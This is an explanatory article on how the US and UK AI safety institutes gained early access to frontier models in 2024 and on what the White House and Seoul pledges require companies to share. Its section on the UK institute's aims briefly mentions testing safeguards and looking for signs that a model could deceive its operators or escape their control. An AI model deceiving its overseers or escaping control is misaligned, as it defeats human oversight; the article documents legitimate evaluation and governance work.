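# Early government access to AI models and the White House and Seoul pledges to share risk information

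## The pledges, the institutes and the 2024 agreements

Leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) voluntarily promised the White House in July 2023, and governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, that they would share information about the risks of their models. During 2024, some of these companies also let two new government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Safety Institute, test models before their public release. US officials said their part of the testing built on the promises to the White House. This raises the question of whether early access fulfilled the promises or was a separate kind of cooperation.

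### Frontier models and tests before release

A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British institute, calls the term contested and uses it for the cutting edge of the technology, which it describes as offering the most opportunity and also posing new risks. Most of the models at issue are general-purpose language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model may become able to help with cyberattacks as it gains general skill at programming, even if its developer did not design it for that, and the developer finds out by testing.

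British officials used "evaluation" to mean a systematic assessment of an AI system's safety-related properties. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before the company releases the model, and pre-deployment access is the permission an outside tester needs to do it. The UK institute began with four areas of interest. It wanted to know how much a model could help a malicious user, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and what harm the model might do in ordinary use, such as bias or manipulation. It also planned to test safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and to look for signs that a model could deceive its operators or escape their control.

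*Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung's account of the UK institute's work up to November 2024, describes how its staff tested models. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model to give a quick measure of its abilities. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat work through scenarios with the model in depth. The institute also ran human uplift studies, which resemble clinical trials. Novices or computer science students try a potentially harmful task with the model's help, and researchers measure whether the model improved their performance.

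Companies test their own models, but governments have reasons to test them too. In *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, a UK government press release from November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that until then only the developers had tested new models, and that nobody should rely on them to "mark their own homework". Outsiders could not verify the companies' results, and the companies had no common standard for producing them. Governments also have knowledge that companies lack. A tester may need state secrets to judge whether a model's instructions for a chemical weapon would work, and the UK government argued that only governments could run such evaluations.

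The case for testing early is that release is hard to undo. Before release, a developer can still strengthen a safeguard or hold the model back, and a government can prepare the agencies that would have to deal with the consequences. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), nobody can recall the copies. The UK institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, and testing after release serves that aim less well. Officials warned, however, that evaluations might miss the limits of what a model can do, and they ruled out declaring any system safe.

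### The sequence of events

The promises, the institutes and the first joint tests all fell within about a year and a half.

- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accept eight voluntary commitments. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the second of the eight concerns sharing information on AI risks with governments and across the industry. This second commitment is the White House pledge.
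- 1–2 November 2023: The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British and American governments each announce an AI safety institute.
- 1 April 2024: The two governments sign an agreement on cooperation between their institutes.
- 21 May 2024: At the Seoul summit sixteen companies, from countries including the United States and China, agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Paragraphs VII and VIII, on transparency, are the Seoul pledge. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, the companies undertake to share detail they cannot publish with trusted actors, including their home governments. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters.
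- 29 August 2024: The US institute announces agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on access to new models.
- November and December 2024: The two institutes publish reports on joint tests, the first on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second on OpenAI's o1.

### The two institutes

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers announced in April 2023 and backed with an initial £100 million. On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, the government made the taskforce a permanent body. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its first task was to have tests ready before the release of the powerful models that ministers expected in 2024, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

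That same day ten countries, the European Union and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI endorsed a statement on testing. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed that models should be tested for potentially harmful capabilities both before and after release. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring outside evaluations of models developed in their countries, and planned to share the results with other countries where the models would be used, if they could do so safely. The statement did not require anyone to submit a model.

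Vice President Kamala Harris had announced the American institute a day earlier, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's agency for measurement and technical standards. The department's announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), linked the institute to an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed that week. The institute was to develop standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could evaluate new risks.

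Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model. The UK government said its institute was not a regulator, would not be responsible for release decisions and would depend on companies for access to their systems. Leading companies had promised priority access to the institute's predecessor, the taskforce, earlier in 2023, but ministers could say only that they would seek the same for the institute. A year later, Ilott and Leung reported a government plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it required. The US institute of 2023 was created through an executive order and a departmental announcement. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would provide a statutory basis for an AI centre at NIST by directing the Secretary of Commerce to set one up.

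Both bodies changed their names in 2025. Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, announced on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the parliamentary science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

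The American change came on 3 June and was more political. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST and would still do testing through voluntary agreements with developers, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and resist what he regarded as burdensome regulation of American technology abroad.

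The US body has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on 12 October 2026. The wording matches President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI", short for "Super Intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes that campaign. The older names are correct for the events of 2024, and "US institute" and "UK institute" refer to the two bodies under all their names.

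### The agreements of 2024

The US institute had an agreement with its British counterpart almost five months before it announced any with a developer. Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed it on 1 April 2024. It was a memorandum of understanding, which sets out intentions and normally has no legal force. *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the UK government's summary, says the institutes "intend" to develop a shared approach to evaluations, do technical research together, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test.

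That joint test was to be on a publicly accessible model, so the agreement did not itself commit anyone to joint testing before release. The institutes would share information with each other only as national laws and contracts allowed. A company that gave one institute access could therefore, in principle, use its contract to limit what that institute told the other.

The UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic launched it in June 2024 and passed the results to the US institute, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. By November, there had been several joint exercises with the US government, according to Ilott and Leung.

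The US institute gained its own access to the models through agreements of 29 August 2024, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. These too were memoranda of understanding, and Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding. NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with the UK institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, told FedScoop that the collaboration strengthened the company's ability to find and reduce risks.

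### Access to a model and knowledge about it

NIST connected the August agreements to the White House commitments only in general terms. It wrote that evaluations under the agreements would build on Biden's executive order and on the commitments developers had made to his administration, but it did not specify which of the eight commitments it meant. A government test of an unreleased model easily fits the first, in which the companies committed to testing their systems before release, partly through independent experts. The White House pledge is the second and concerns sharing information, which a company may or may not do when it opens a model to testers.

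A developer can give an institute early access to a model without sharing what it already knows about the model's risks. If the institute gets two weeks with a new model, its testers learn only what they find in that time. The developer may already have months of its own test results, a record of how users got round the safeguards on its previous model, and a fair idea of which new ability most worries its staff, and it can keep all of this to itself. It could also share risk information, in the ordinary sense of the words, by sending officials a frank account of a dangerous capability without ever letting them use the model.

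Test results are also information about risk. Officials may have better grounds for trusting their own findings than a company's report, for the reason Sunak gave, and Ilott and Leung argued that evaluations give governments an empirical basis for deciding whether and how to intervene. Early access can therefore serve the purpose of the pledges even if a company volunteers nothing else, though how far it does so depends partly on what the company tells the testers. In a short test, they can focus on what worried the developer if they know what that was, but otherwise they have to guess what to look for.

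It also matters which government receives the information. The Seoul pledge extends to "trusted actors" in general, and the UK institute could reasonably count as one. But when the UK institute alone tests a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, both American companies, US officials learn the results only if the British or the company share them.

In the founding paper for its institute, the UK government made evaluation and information exchange separate functions. Under information exchange, officials observed that developers had no clear channels for sharing information with government, and suggested a process for companies to disclose information about their systems to bodies responsible for public safety. Neither the UK nor the US government mentioned such a process when announcing the 2024 agreements. The April agreement covers information sharing between the two institutes, and the feedback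 that NIST described in August goes from the government to the companies. NIST announced access to models, though company staff may well have explained a great deal to the testers during their joint research.

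## What the White House and Seoul texts ask companies to share

Whether the companies owed officials an account of what they knew depends on the wording of their pledges. That wording is looser than the accompanying announcements, and the White House and Seoul texts differ on what a company should share and with whom.

### The White House pledge

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the July 2023 commitments. The second commitment has a title and one paragraph. In the title, companies promise to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities (emergent ones are those the developer didn't plan), and attempts to circumvent safeguards. This is a promise to make an effort, which a company could do for years without sending officials anything.

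The paragraph under the title contains one firm duty. Companies "commit to establish or join a forum or mechanism", with the stated purpose of developing and adopting shared standards and best practices, such as NIST's voluntary guidance on managing AI risk. Information sharing appears only in the next sentence, which says the forum "can facilitate" it for new capabilities and emerging threats. A company that joined and shared nothing would not have broken that sentence. The companies also promise, in firmer wording, that they "will engage closely with governments", but the same promise covers civil society and academia and ends with "as appropriate". The White House named nobody to decide what is appropriate, so in practice each company decides for itself.

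The forum duty was easy to meet. Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) lists information sharing among companies and governments as one of the body's three areas of work for the coming year. All its members have since signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities, but *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and between firms. Sharing with government is even looser. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) gives the example of a developer briefing an agency on a new capability or early red-teaming results, and adds that such exchanges may be informal and depend on what both sides find useful.

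Companies outside that body could comply by joining a consortium that NIST set up around the US institute. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) accepted membership as meeting the forum duty and found that all sixteen companies that had signed by the end of 2024 were members. The researchers found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through the consortium.

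Officials described the pledge in stronger terms than its text supports. The White House's July fact sheet said that companies "commit to sharing information" with governments, leaving out the pledge's words "work toward". The White House repeated the sentence two months later in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). A law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), stayed closer to the pledge, saying that companies "will work to enhance" information sharing. People who read only the fact sheet could reasonably have believed that the companies had promised to tell the government what they found. The fact sheet is narrower than the pledge in one respect, because its examples of what companies would share do not include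 dangerous capabilities.

### Which models the pledge covers, and for how long

Where a White House commitment from July 2023 mentions particular models, it covers only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind the leaders could therefore release its best model yet without these commitments covering it. The word "current" is also unclear. If it means July 2023, nearly all the major models released since are covered. If the frontier moves with each release, only a model that beats all its rivals is covered.

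Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed a revised text in September 2023. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compares models with the signing company's own most advanced model, so it also covers developers behind the frontier. The White House presented this version as the promise of the eight new companies, and it is unclear whether the first seven also adopted it.

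Comparing a model with the company's own best model also leaves gaps. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks and that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That dispute was about public reporting, but a company could use the same argument to claim that the September wording doesn't cover a model.

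The limit on which models are in scope may not apply to the sharing pledge. Five of the other commitments refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope", but the sharing pledge, which is the second commitment, mentions no particular models. On this reading, companies should also work toward sharing what they know about older and weaker models. That makes sense for attempts to circumvent safeguards, since most of these happen once a model is on the market.

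The September text also adds a qualifier. The forum can facilitate sharing "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Companies write their own contracts, so a developer that had promised confidentiality to a customer or partner could cite that promise as a reason to withhold information.

In both versions, companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. The White House did not specify whose regulations would count, or whether one commitment could lapse while the other seven continued.

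Biden's executive order of October 2023 came close to replacing the second commitment. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) explains that the order directed the commerce secretary to make developers of certain powerful models report their red-teaming results to the government, and that the department proposed a rule for quarterly reports. President Trump later rescinded the order. Wang and colleagues point out that the voluntary commitments survived this. They seem right, because the companies had promised to keep the commitments until regulation replaced them, and the rescinded order can no longer do that.

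It is less clear whether the European Union's AI Act could end a company's promise to the White House, but the regulation meant is more naturally American. The Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches a set level of capability, and a company could argue that this European law counts and its promise has lapsed. However, a notice to Brussels does not inform the US government, and the White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations that the administration and Congress would create.

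### The Seoul pledge

Nine of the sixteen companies that agreed to the Seoul text had already signed the White House commitments. In the Seoul preamble, all sixteen affirm a list of current best practices, one of which is "to work toward information sharing". The wording matches the title of the White House pledge but leaves out the governments and the three subjects. The Seoul text extended the weakest part of that pledge to companies such as xAI and Mistral AI, which had not signed the earlier text.

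The numbered paragraphs are more specific. In paragraph I, companies undertake to assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, including before deployment. They should also consider, "as appropriate", the results of outside evaluations, such as those by independent testers, their home governments or other bodies those governments think suitable. A company is thus expected to consider any outside results that exist, but it does not have to arrange the tests. Under this paragraph, information passes from the evaluator to the company, the opposite direction from the White House pledge.

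Under paragraph VII, companies will be open with the public about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, with two exceptions. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it is commercially sensitive and the damage from publishing it would be disproportionate to the benefit for society. The wording could also mean that the test of proportion applies to both exceptions.

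A company that withholds information from the public on these grounds "should still share" it with trusted actors, including its home government or an appointed body. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* likewise reported that the exceptions limit what the public learns and that companies are still expected to give governments the detail.

This promise is broad because paragraphs I to VI cover most of what a company does about severe risks, including its risk assessments, the thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable, how close a model has come to them, and its plans for a model that crosses one. A company whose tests put a new model just below its threshold for cyberattacks would have something to report under paragraph VII. Under the White House pledge, the same company could instead point to its membership of a forum as evidence that it was keeping its commitment.

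Paragraph VII is weak because it says companies "should" share information, again adds "as appropriate", and sets no date. Pistillo and Stix, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to make it more specific about when companies should report and to whom. They proposed that companies report early signs of a dangerous capability to the AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests revealed them. They also reviewed four earlier voluntary frameworks, including the White House commitments, and concluded that none required companies to share such information before deployment.

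At least one company weakened the promise further in its own policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment, quotes xAI's safety framework, under which the company "may" give government agencies unredacted versions of its documents "as necessities dictate". In Seoul, xAI had agreed that it should share such detail.

Under paragraph VIII, companies explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments help assess the risks of their models, judge whether their safety frameworks are adequate, and check whether the companies follow them. The words "if at all" mean that a company need not involve governments, but if it does not, it must say so openly to comply.

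A 2025 dispute between Google and sixty British parliamentarians was partly about how fully a company must explain the role of outsiders. TIME reported that Google had said "third-party external testers" examined its Gemini 2.5 Pro model but had not named them. The parliamentarians considered this a breach of the Seoul commitments, while Google maintained that it was fulfilling them. The parliamentarians had the better argument on this point, because Paragraph VIII lists governments among the outsiders whose role a company should explain, and Google's phrase did not show whether a government had been involved.

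### What "home government" means for the UK institute

Under the Seoul definition, the US government is the home government of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The British government co-hosted the summit and announced the commitments, but it was not the home government of any of the original sixteen companies, none of which has its headquarters in Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the signatory is Google.

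The UK institute can still receive information about an American model as a trusted actor if the company chooses to share it. The US government could also choose to accept the institute as the "appointed body" of paragraph VII or as a suitable evaluator under paragraph I. The text does not specify who appoints that body, but the home government is the obvious candidate.

It is less clear whether an American company could satisfy paragraph VII by informing the UK institute alone. If "including" only introduces examples, informing any trusted actor is enough. If it specifies who must be among the recipients, the company has to inform the US government or its appointed body. The second interpretation fits the text better, because home governments and their appointed bodies are the only recipients named and the companies defined "home governments".

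### What companies agreed to at Bletchley

Some accusations of broken promises are based on announcements at the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models together before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, later quoted Sunak's announcement in its newsletter and wrote that the commitments seemed to "have fallen through". It cited a Politico report that several developers had not given the UK institute their models before release.

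The statement that participants endorsed is much weaker than the speech and does not oblige any company to hand over a model. In the UK government's published version, companies and governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They also acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to test their systems, and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes of the session into practice together.

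The statement tied each government's role in outside evaluation to models from its own country, so an American model was mainly a matter for the US government, as it later was under the Seoul definition. Governments of other countries where the model was used remained responsible for protecting their own citizens, but gained no right to test it.

A UK government press release described the statement as an agreed plan for safety testing. It quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who praised the new institute but did not promise it access to their models. In May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute wrote that leading companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations", which is a fairer summary. A company that refused all cooperation with governments on testing would have gone against what it endorsed at Bletchley, but it could have delayed access or worked only with its own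 government without breaking the statement, though either would have disappointed Sunak.

Critics have a stronger case when they cite the June 2023 promise of priority access. Sunak named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and spoke of "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies had pledged to share. It is still fair to hold the three companies to the promise, but only as Sunak worded it, and "priority" access need not come before release.

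### Five tests, and a company that gives no access

Neither the White House nor the Seoul text has a procedure for deciding whether a company has kept its commitments. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* noted that the July commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Wang and colleagues had to devise their own scoring criteria for all eight commitments. Two of the researchers scored each company separately and disagreed on about a quarter of the first scores. The team attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording.

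The table turns the two pledges into five questions about a company's conduct.

| Test | White House pledge | Seoul pledge |
|---|---|---|
| What must the company share? | Literally, nothing specific, as long as it joins or sets up a forum. By purpose, what it knows about the three kinds of risk in the title. | How it carries out paragraphs I to VI, including detail it withholds from the public, and how outsiders take part in assessing risk. |
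| With whom? | Other companies and governments. The US government is the only one named. | The public. Withheld detail goes to trusted actors, including the home government or an appointed body. |
| When? | No date. | No date for sharing. Companies assess risks before deployment, and their safety frameworks were due by early 2025. |
| About which models? | Those beyond the industry frontier (July 2023) or beyond the company's own best (September 2023), if the limit applies to this pledge at all. | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. |
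| How could anyone tell? | Forum membership is usually public. What members tell each other or officials usually is not. | Anyone can check the public explanations. Only the company and the recipients know what non-public detail changed hands. |

Suppose an American company has signed both texts and joined the Frontier Model Forum. Its own tests show that its new model, the most capable in the industry, gives real help with cyberattacks. The company publishes a short system card (a report on the model's abilities and safety tests) that mentions the finding in general terms. It doesn't give either institute access to the model and tells officials nothing more.

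On a literal reading, the company kept the White House pledge when it joined the forum. It can say that it is working toward sharing, and outsiders could not easily show otherwise. It also meets paragraph I of the Seoul text, because there are no outside results to consider, and it could satisfy paragraph VIII with one sentence in the system card stating that no government tested the model. Paragraph VII is harder to satisfy, because the details of the cyberattack tests are the kind of information a company would keep from the public but should still share with trusted actors. The company would have to argue that sharing them was not "appropriate", or that it only needed to share them with the other members of its forum.

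The company has broken both pledges if they are read by their purpose, which was for governments to learn about dangers that developers already knew of. Joining a forum was a means to that end, but in this case the government learned almost nothing. The company would remedy this by sending the US institute a full account of its tests.

The literal reading is defensible because the promises were voluntary and cautiously worded, and a company held to more than it accepted has a reason not to sign the next pledge. A pledge's purpose also does not settle how much a company must share or how soon. But the literal reading makes the title of the White House pledge almost meaningless, since a company could work toward sharing forever without sharing anything. The companies also benefited from the stronger version. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprinted the commitments and linked to the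 fact sheet, in which the White House told the public that the companies were committing to share information with governments. Reading the pledge by its purpose is therefore the better guide to what governments could expect to learn, but the literal reading is safer for accusing a particular company of a breach.

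## Which companies gave which institute early access

Neither pledge required companies to let government staff use unreleased models, so signing one doesn't show that a company did. By the end of 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had each given the US and UK institutes early access to at least one model, and Google DeepMind had reportedly given the UK institute early access. Evidence is lacking that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or xAI gave either institute early access that year. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the US institute in May 2026.

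In the table, the dates beside models are release dates. Entries marked "reported" come from the press, and the other positive entries come from the companies or governments.

| Company | UK institute: early access in 2024 | US institute: early access in 2024 | Announced agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June (reported). Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October. | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October. | US: August 2024, renegotiated by May 2026. UK: 2025. |
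| OpenAI | Research version of o1-preview, September. o1, December. | Research version of o1-preview, September. o1, December. | US: August 2024, renegotiated by May 2026. UK: by September 2024, and another in 2025. |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini Ultra, early 2024 (reported). | None known. | US: May 2026. UK: late 2025. |
| Microsoft | None known. | None known. | US and UK: May 2026. |
| xAI | None known. | None known. | US: May 2026. UK: none known. |
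| Meta | None by April (reported). Unknown after that. | None known. | US: none by June 2026 (reported), unknown since. UK: none known. |
| Amazon | None known. | None known. | None known. |

### The first British tests and the dispute of April 2024

After the Bletchley summit, *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, listed the companies that were supposed to take part in government testing as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI is not on that list, but UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, reported Sunak's claim that the companies at the summit, including xAI, had granted the UK "privileged access" to their technology. UKTN added that it was unclear whether the testing plan was voluntary or binding. Neither source shows that a particular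 company handed over a particular model.

The first signs of access came in early 2024. The Financial Times reported, according to The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, that the institute had begun testing existing models and had access to some unreleased ones, including Google's Gemini Ultra. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the institute to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. In February, *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024), a summary of the institute's work by the trade association techUK, stated that pre-deployment testing had begun for companies "such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind".

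The government disclosed less about which models it had tested. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, the institute's chair recalled an announcement in that year's Budget that staff had tested one frontier model before deployment, but he did not name the model or its developer. He wrote of "real engagement" from leading companies on pre-deployment testing and promised to share more in due course. That same month, the institute declined to say which companies' models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

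Politico had already published a much less favourable account in April, reporting that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the UK institute a model before release. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the article, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to do so. Citing four people close to the matter, Politico said OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without giving the institute early access. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, in March without the institute testing it first.

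Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", although his company was working with the institute on how to do it. People at other companies worried that testers might leak trade secrets or delay a release. Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to comply with American rules.

One participant in an online discussion of the article wrote that people at the UK institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called it very wrong. The participant said that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models, but that secrecy about unreleased models made it hard to say more. This is anonymous hearsay, though techUK's mention of Anthropic in February is consistent with it.

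Politico was probably right about the models already on the market. If the UK institute had tested Claude 3 before its release, Clark would have had an obvious reason to say so when a reporter asked, but he explained why such tests were hard. techUK may only have been naming companies that had agreed at Bletchley to testing. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the institutes had had early access to one of its models and called this "an important first step in our partnership", which suggests there had been no earlier test of the kind.

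The objection is more plausible for models still in development. Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet about two months after Politico's article, and the UK institute had tested it before the launch, so Anthropic and the institute may well have been arranging access in April. If so, Politico's sources could have described the past correctly, while people inside the institute who knew about the planned access found the article misleading.

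In May 2024, weeks before a general election, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models for pre-deployment testing, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to report the developer's justification. It treated refusal as a breach of what companies had agreed at Bletchley, which its chair, Greg Clark, described as an agreement to submit new models to the institute.

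The Bletchley statement contains no such commitment, so the MPs' accusation went too far, but their request for names was reasonable. While the institute kept even its cooperating companies secret, outsiders could not tell which developers had refused and which had never been asked. Six months later, under a new government, Ilott and Leung named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "among the companies" that had worked with the institute to test their most advanced models, but they did not name any company that had refused.

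### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024

The UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the US institute had an agreement with Anthropic. FedScoop reported that the UK institute shared the results with the US institute.

By October the US institute was testing Anthropic's models itself. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for two new models records that both institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment. The smaller of the two, Claude 3.5 Haiku, went through Anthropic's own safety evaluations, but the company mentions no government test of it. Even if there was none, Anthropic may have kept to its agreement with the US institute. NIST had announced access to "major new models" without defining "major", which leaves room for a company to release smaller models without a government test.

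OpenAI's first documented case of early access came a month before the joint test of Claude. When it released o1-preview on 12 September, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had recently "formalized agreements" with both institutes and had given them early access to a research version of the model. A research version can differ from the one that customers later use, and OpenAI did not say what the institutes had done with it. The evidence is better for the full o1 model, released in December. NIST reported that staff of both institutes tested o1 for a limited period and shared their findings with OpenAI before the model's release.

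By November 2024, the UK institute had evaluated 16 models, as Ilott and Leung reported. This is not a count of early tests, because the institute also tested models that were already on the market, as it did in an exercise in April 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's October paper, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, mentioned only "several pre-deployment tests" and named no companies. Outsiders can identify at most four models that the institute had early access to by November: Gemini Ultra, the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1-preview. The other twelve may or may not include more models that it tested early.

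Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reported that the institute wanted to work with more companies and that the legislation promised by ministers would make this easier. Officials said companies already cooperated because of the quality of the institute's work. That may be true of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it does not explain why other companies stayed away.

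### Whether the UK had written agreements

Based on public evidence, OpenAI was the only company to announce a formal agreement with the UK institute in 2024. The agreement was probably in writing, since OpenAI described it in the same words as its arrangement with the American institute, which was a written memorandum.

The trade-press article *OpenAI to Provide Government with Early Access to Next Foundation Model* offers little confirmation of this beyond OpenAI's own announcement. In it, McKay wrote that OpenAI's planned American agreement mirrored a recent deal with the British government. That deal may be the older promise of June 2023, because McKay described it as priority access to models for research and safety purposes, which is almost exactly how Sunak had described that promise.

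There is no comparable statement from 2024 for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They are unlikely to have handed over unreleased models without some written terms on confidentiality and security, but they seem to have had no announced, standing agreement that covered future models as well as the one under test.

This made little legal difference, but it affected what outsiders could expect. After NIST's August 2024 announcement, anyone could ask whether Anthropic had given the US institute its latest major model. The UK government had made no similar announcement about Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so if either company had skipped a British test, outsiders could not have pointed to an arrangement it had departed from.

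Formal agreements between the UK and AI developers became more common in 2025. Beaumont (2025), the institute's director, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that the UK government had signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, all of which included commitments to work with the institute. Beaumont also announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind covering shared access to data, joint publications and research on topics such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. Any of these agreements could include early access, but Beaumont did not say that they guaranteed it. By then the institute had tested more than 30 models, about twice as many as a year earlier, but the total again did not separate tests before release from tests after it.

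### Two American agreements in 2024

The US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, then its director, called them "just the start", but the institute announced none with other developers that year. Of the sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments by the end of 2024, two had announced access agreements with the US government.

That proportion is a little unfair, because some signatories, such as the chipmaker Nvidia, were not mainly developers of frontier models. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the first seven companies to sign, all built their own general-purpose models.

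Google DeepMind was apparently the first company to give the UK institute early access, and by November 2024 the institute had publicly named it as a testing partner. Yet the US government, Google's home government under the Seoul text, announced no access agreement with the company until May 2026, 20 months after its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google may have briefed American officials in the meantime, or given them access to a model without an announcement. If it did neither, American officials had to rely on the British for any independent test results on Google's unreleased models.

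### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Under these agreements, the US institute would evaluate the companies' models before release and do related research. NIST added that its earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a spokesperson confirmed these were the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that they are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The US institute had now announced agreements with five developers, but the texts are not public.

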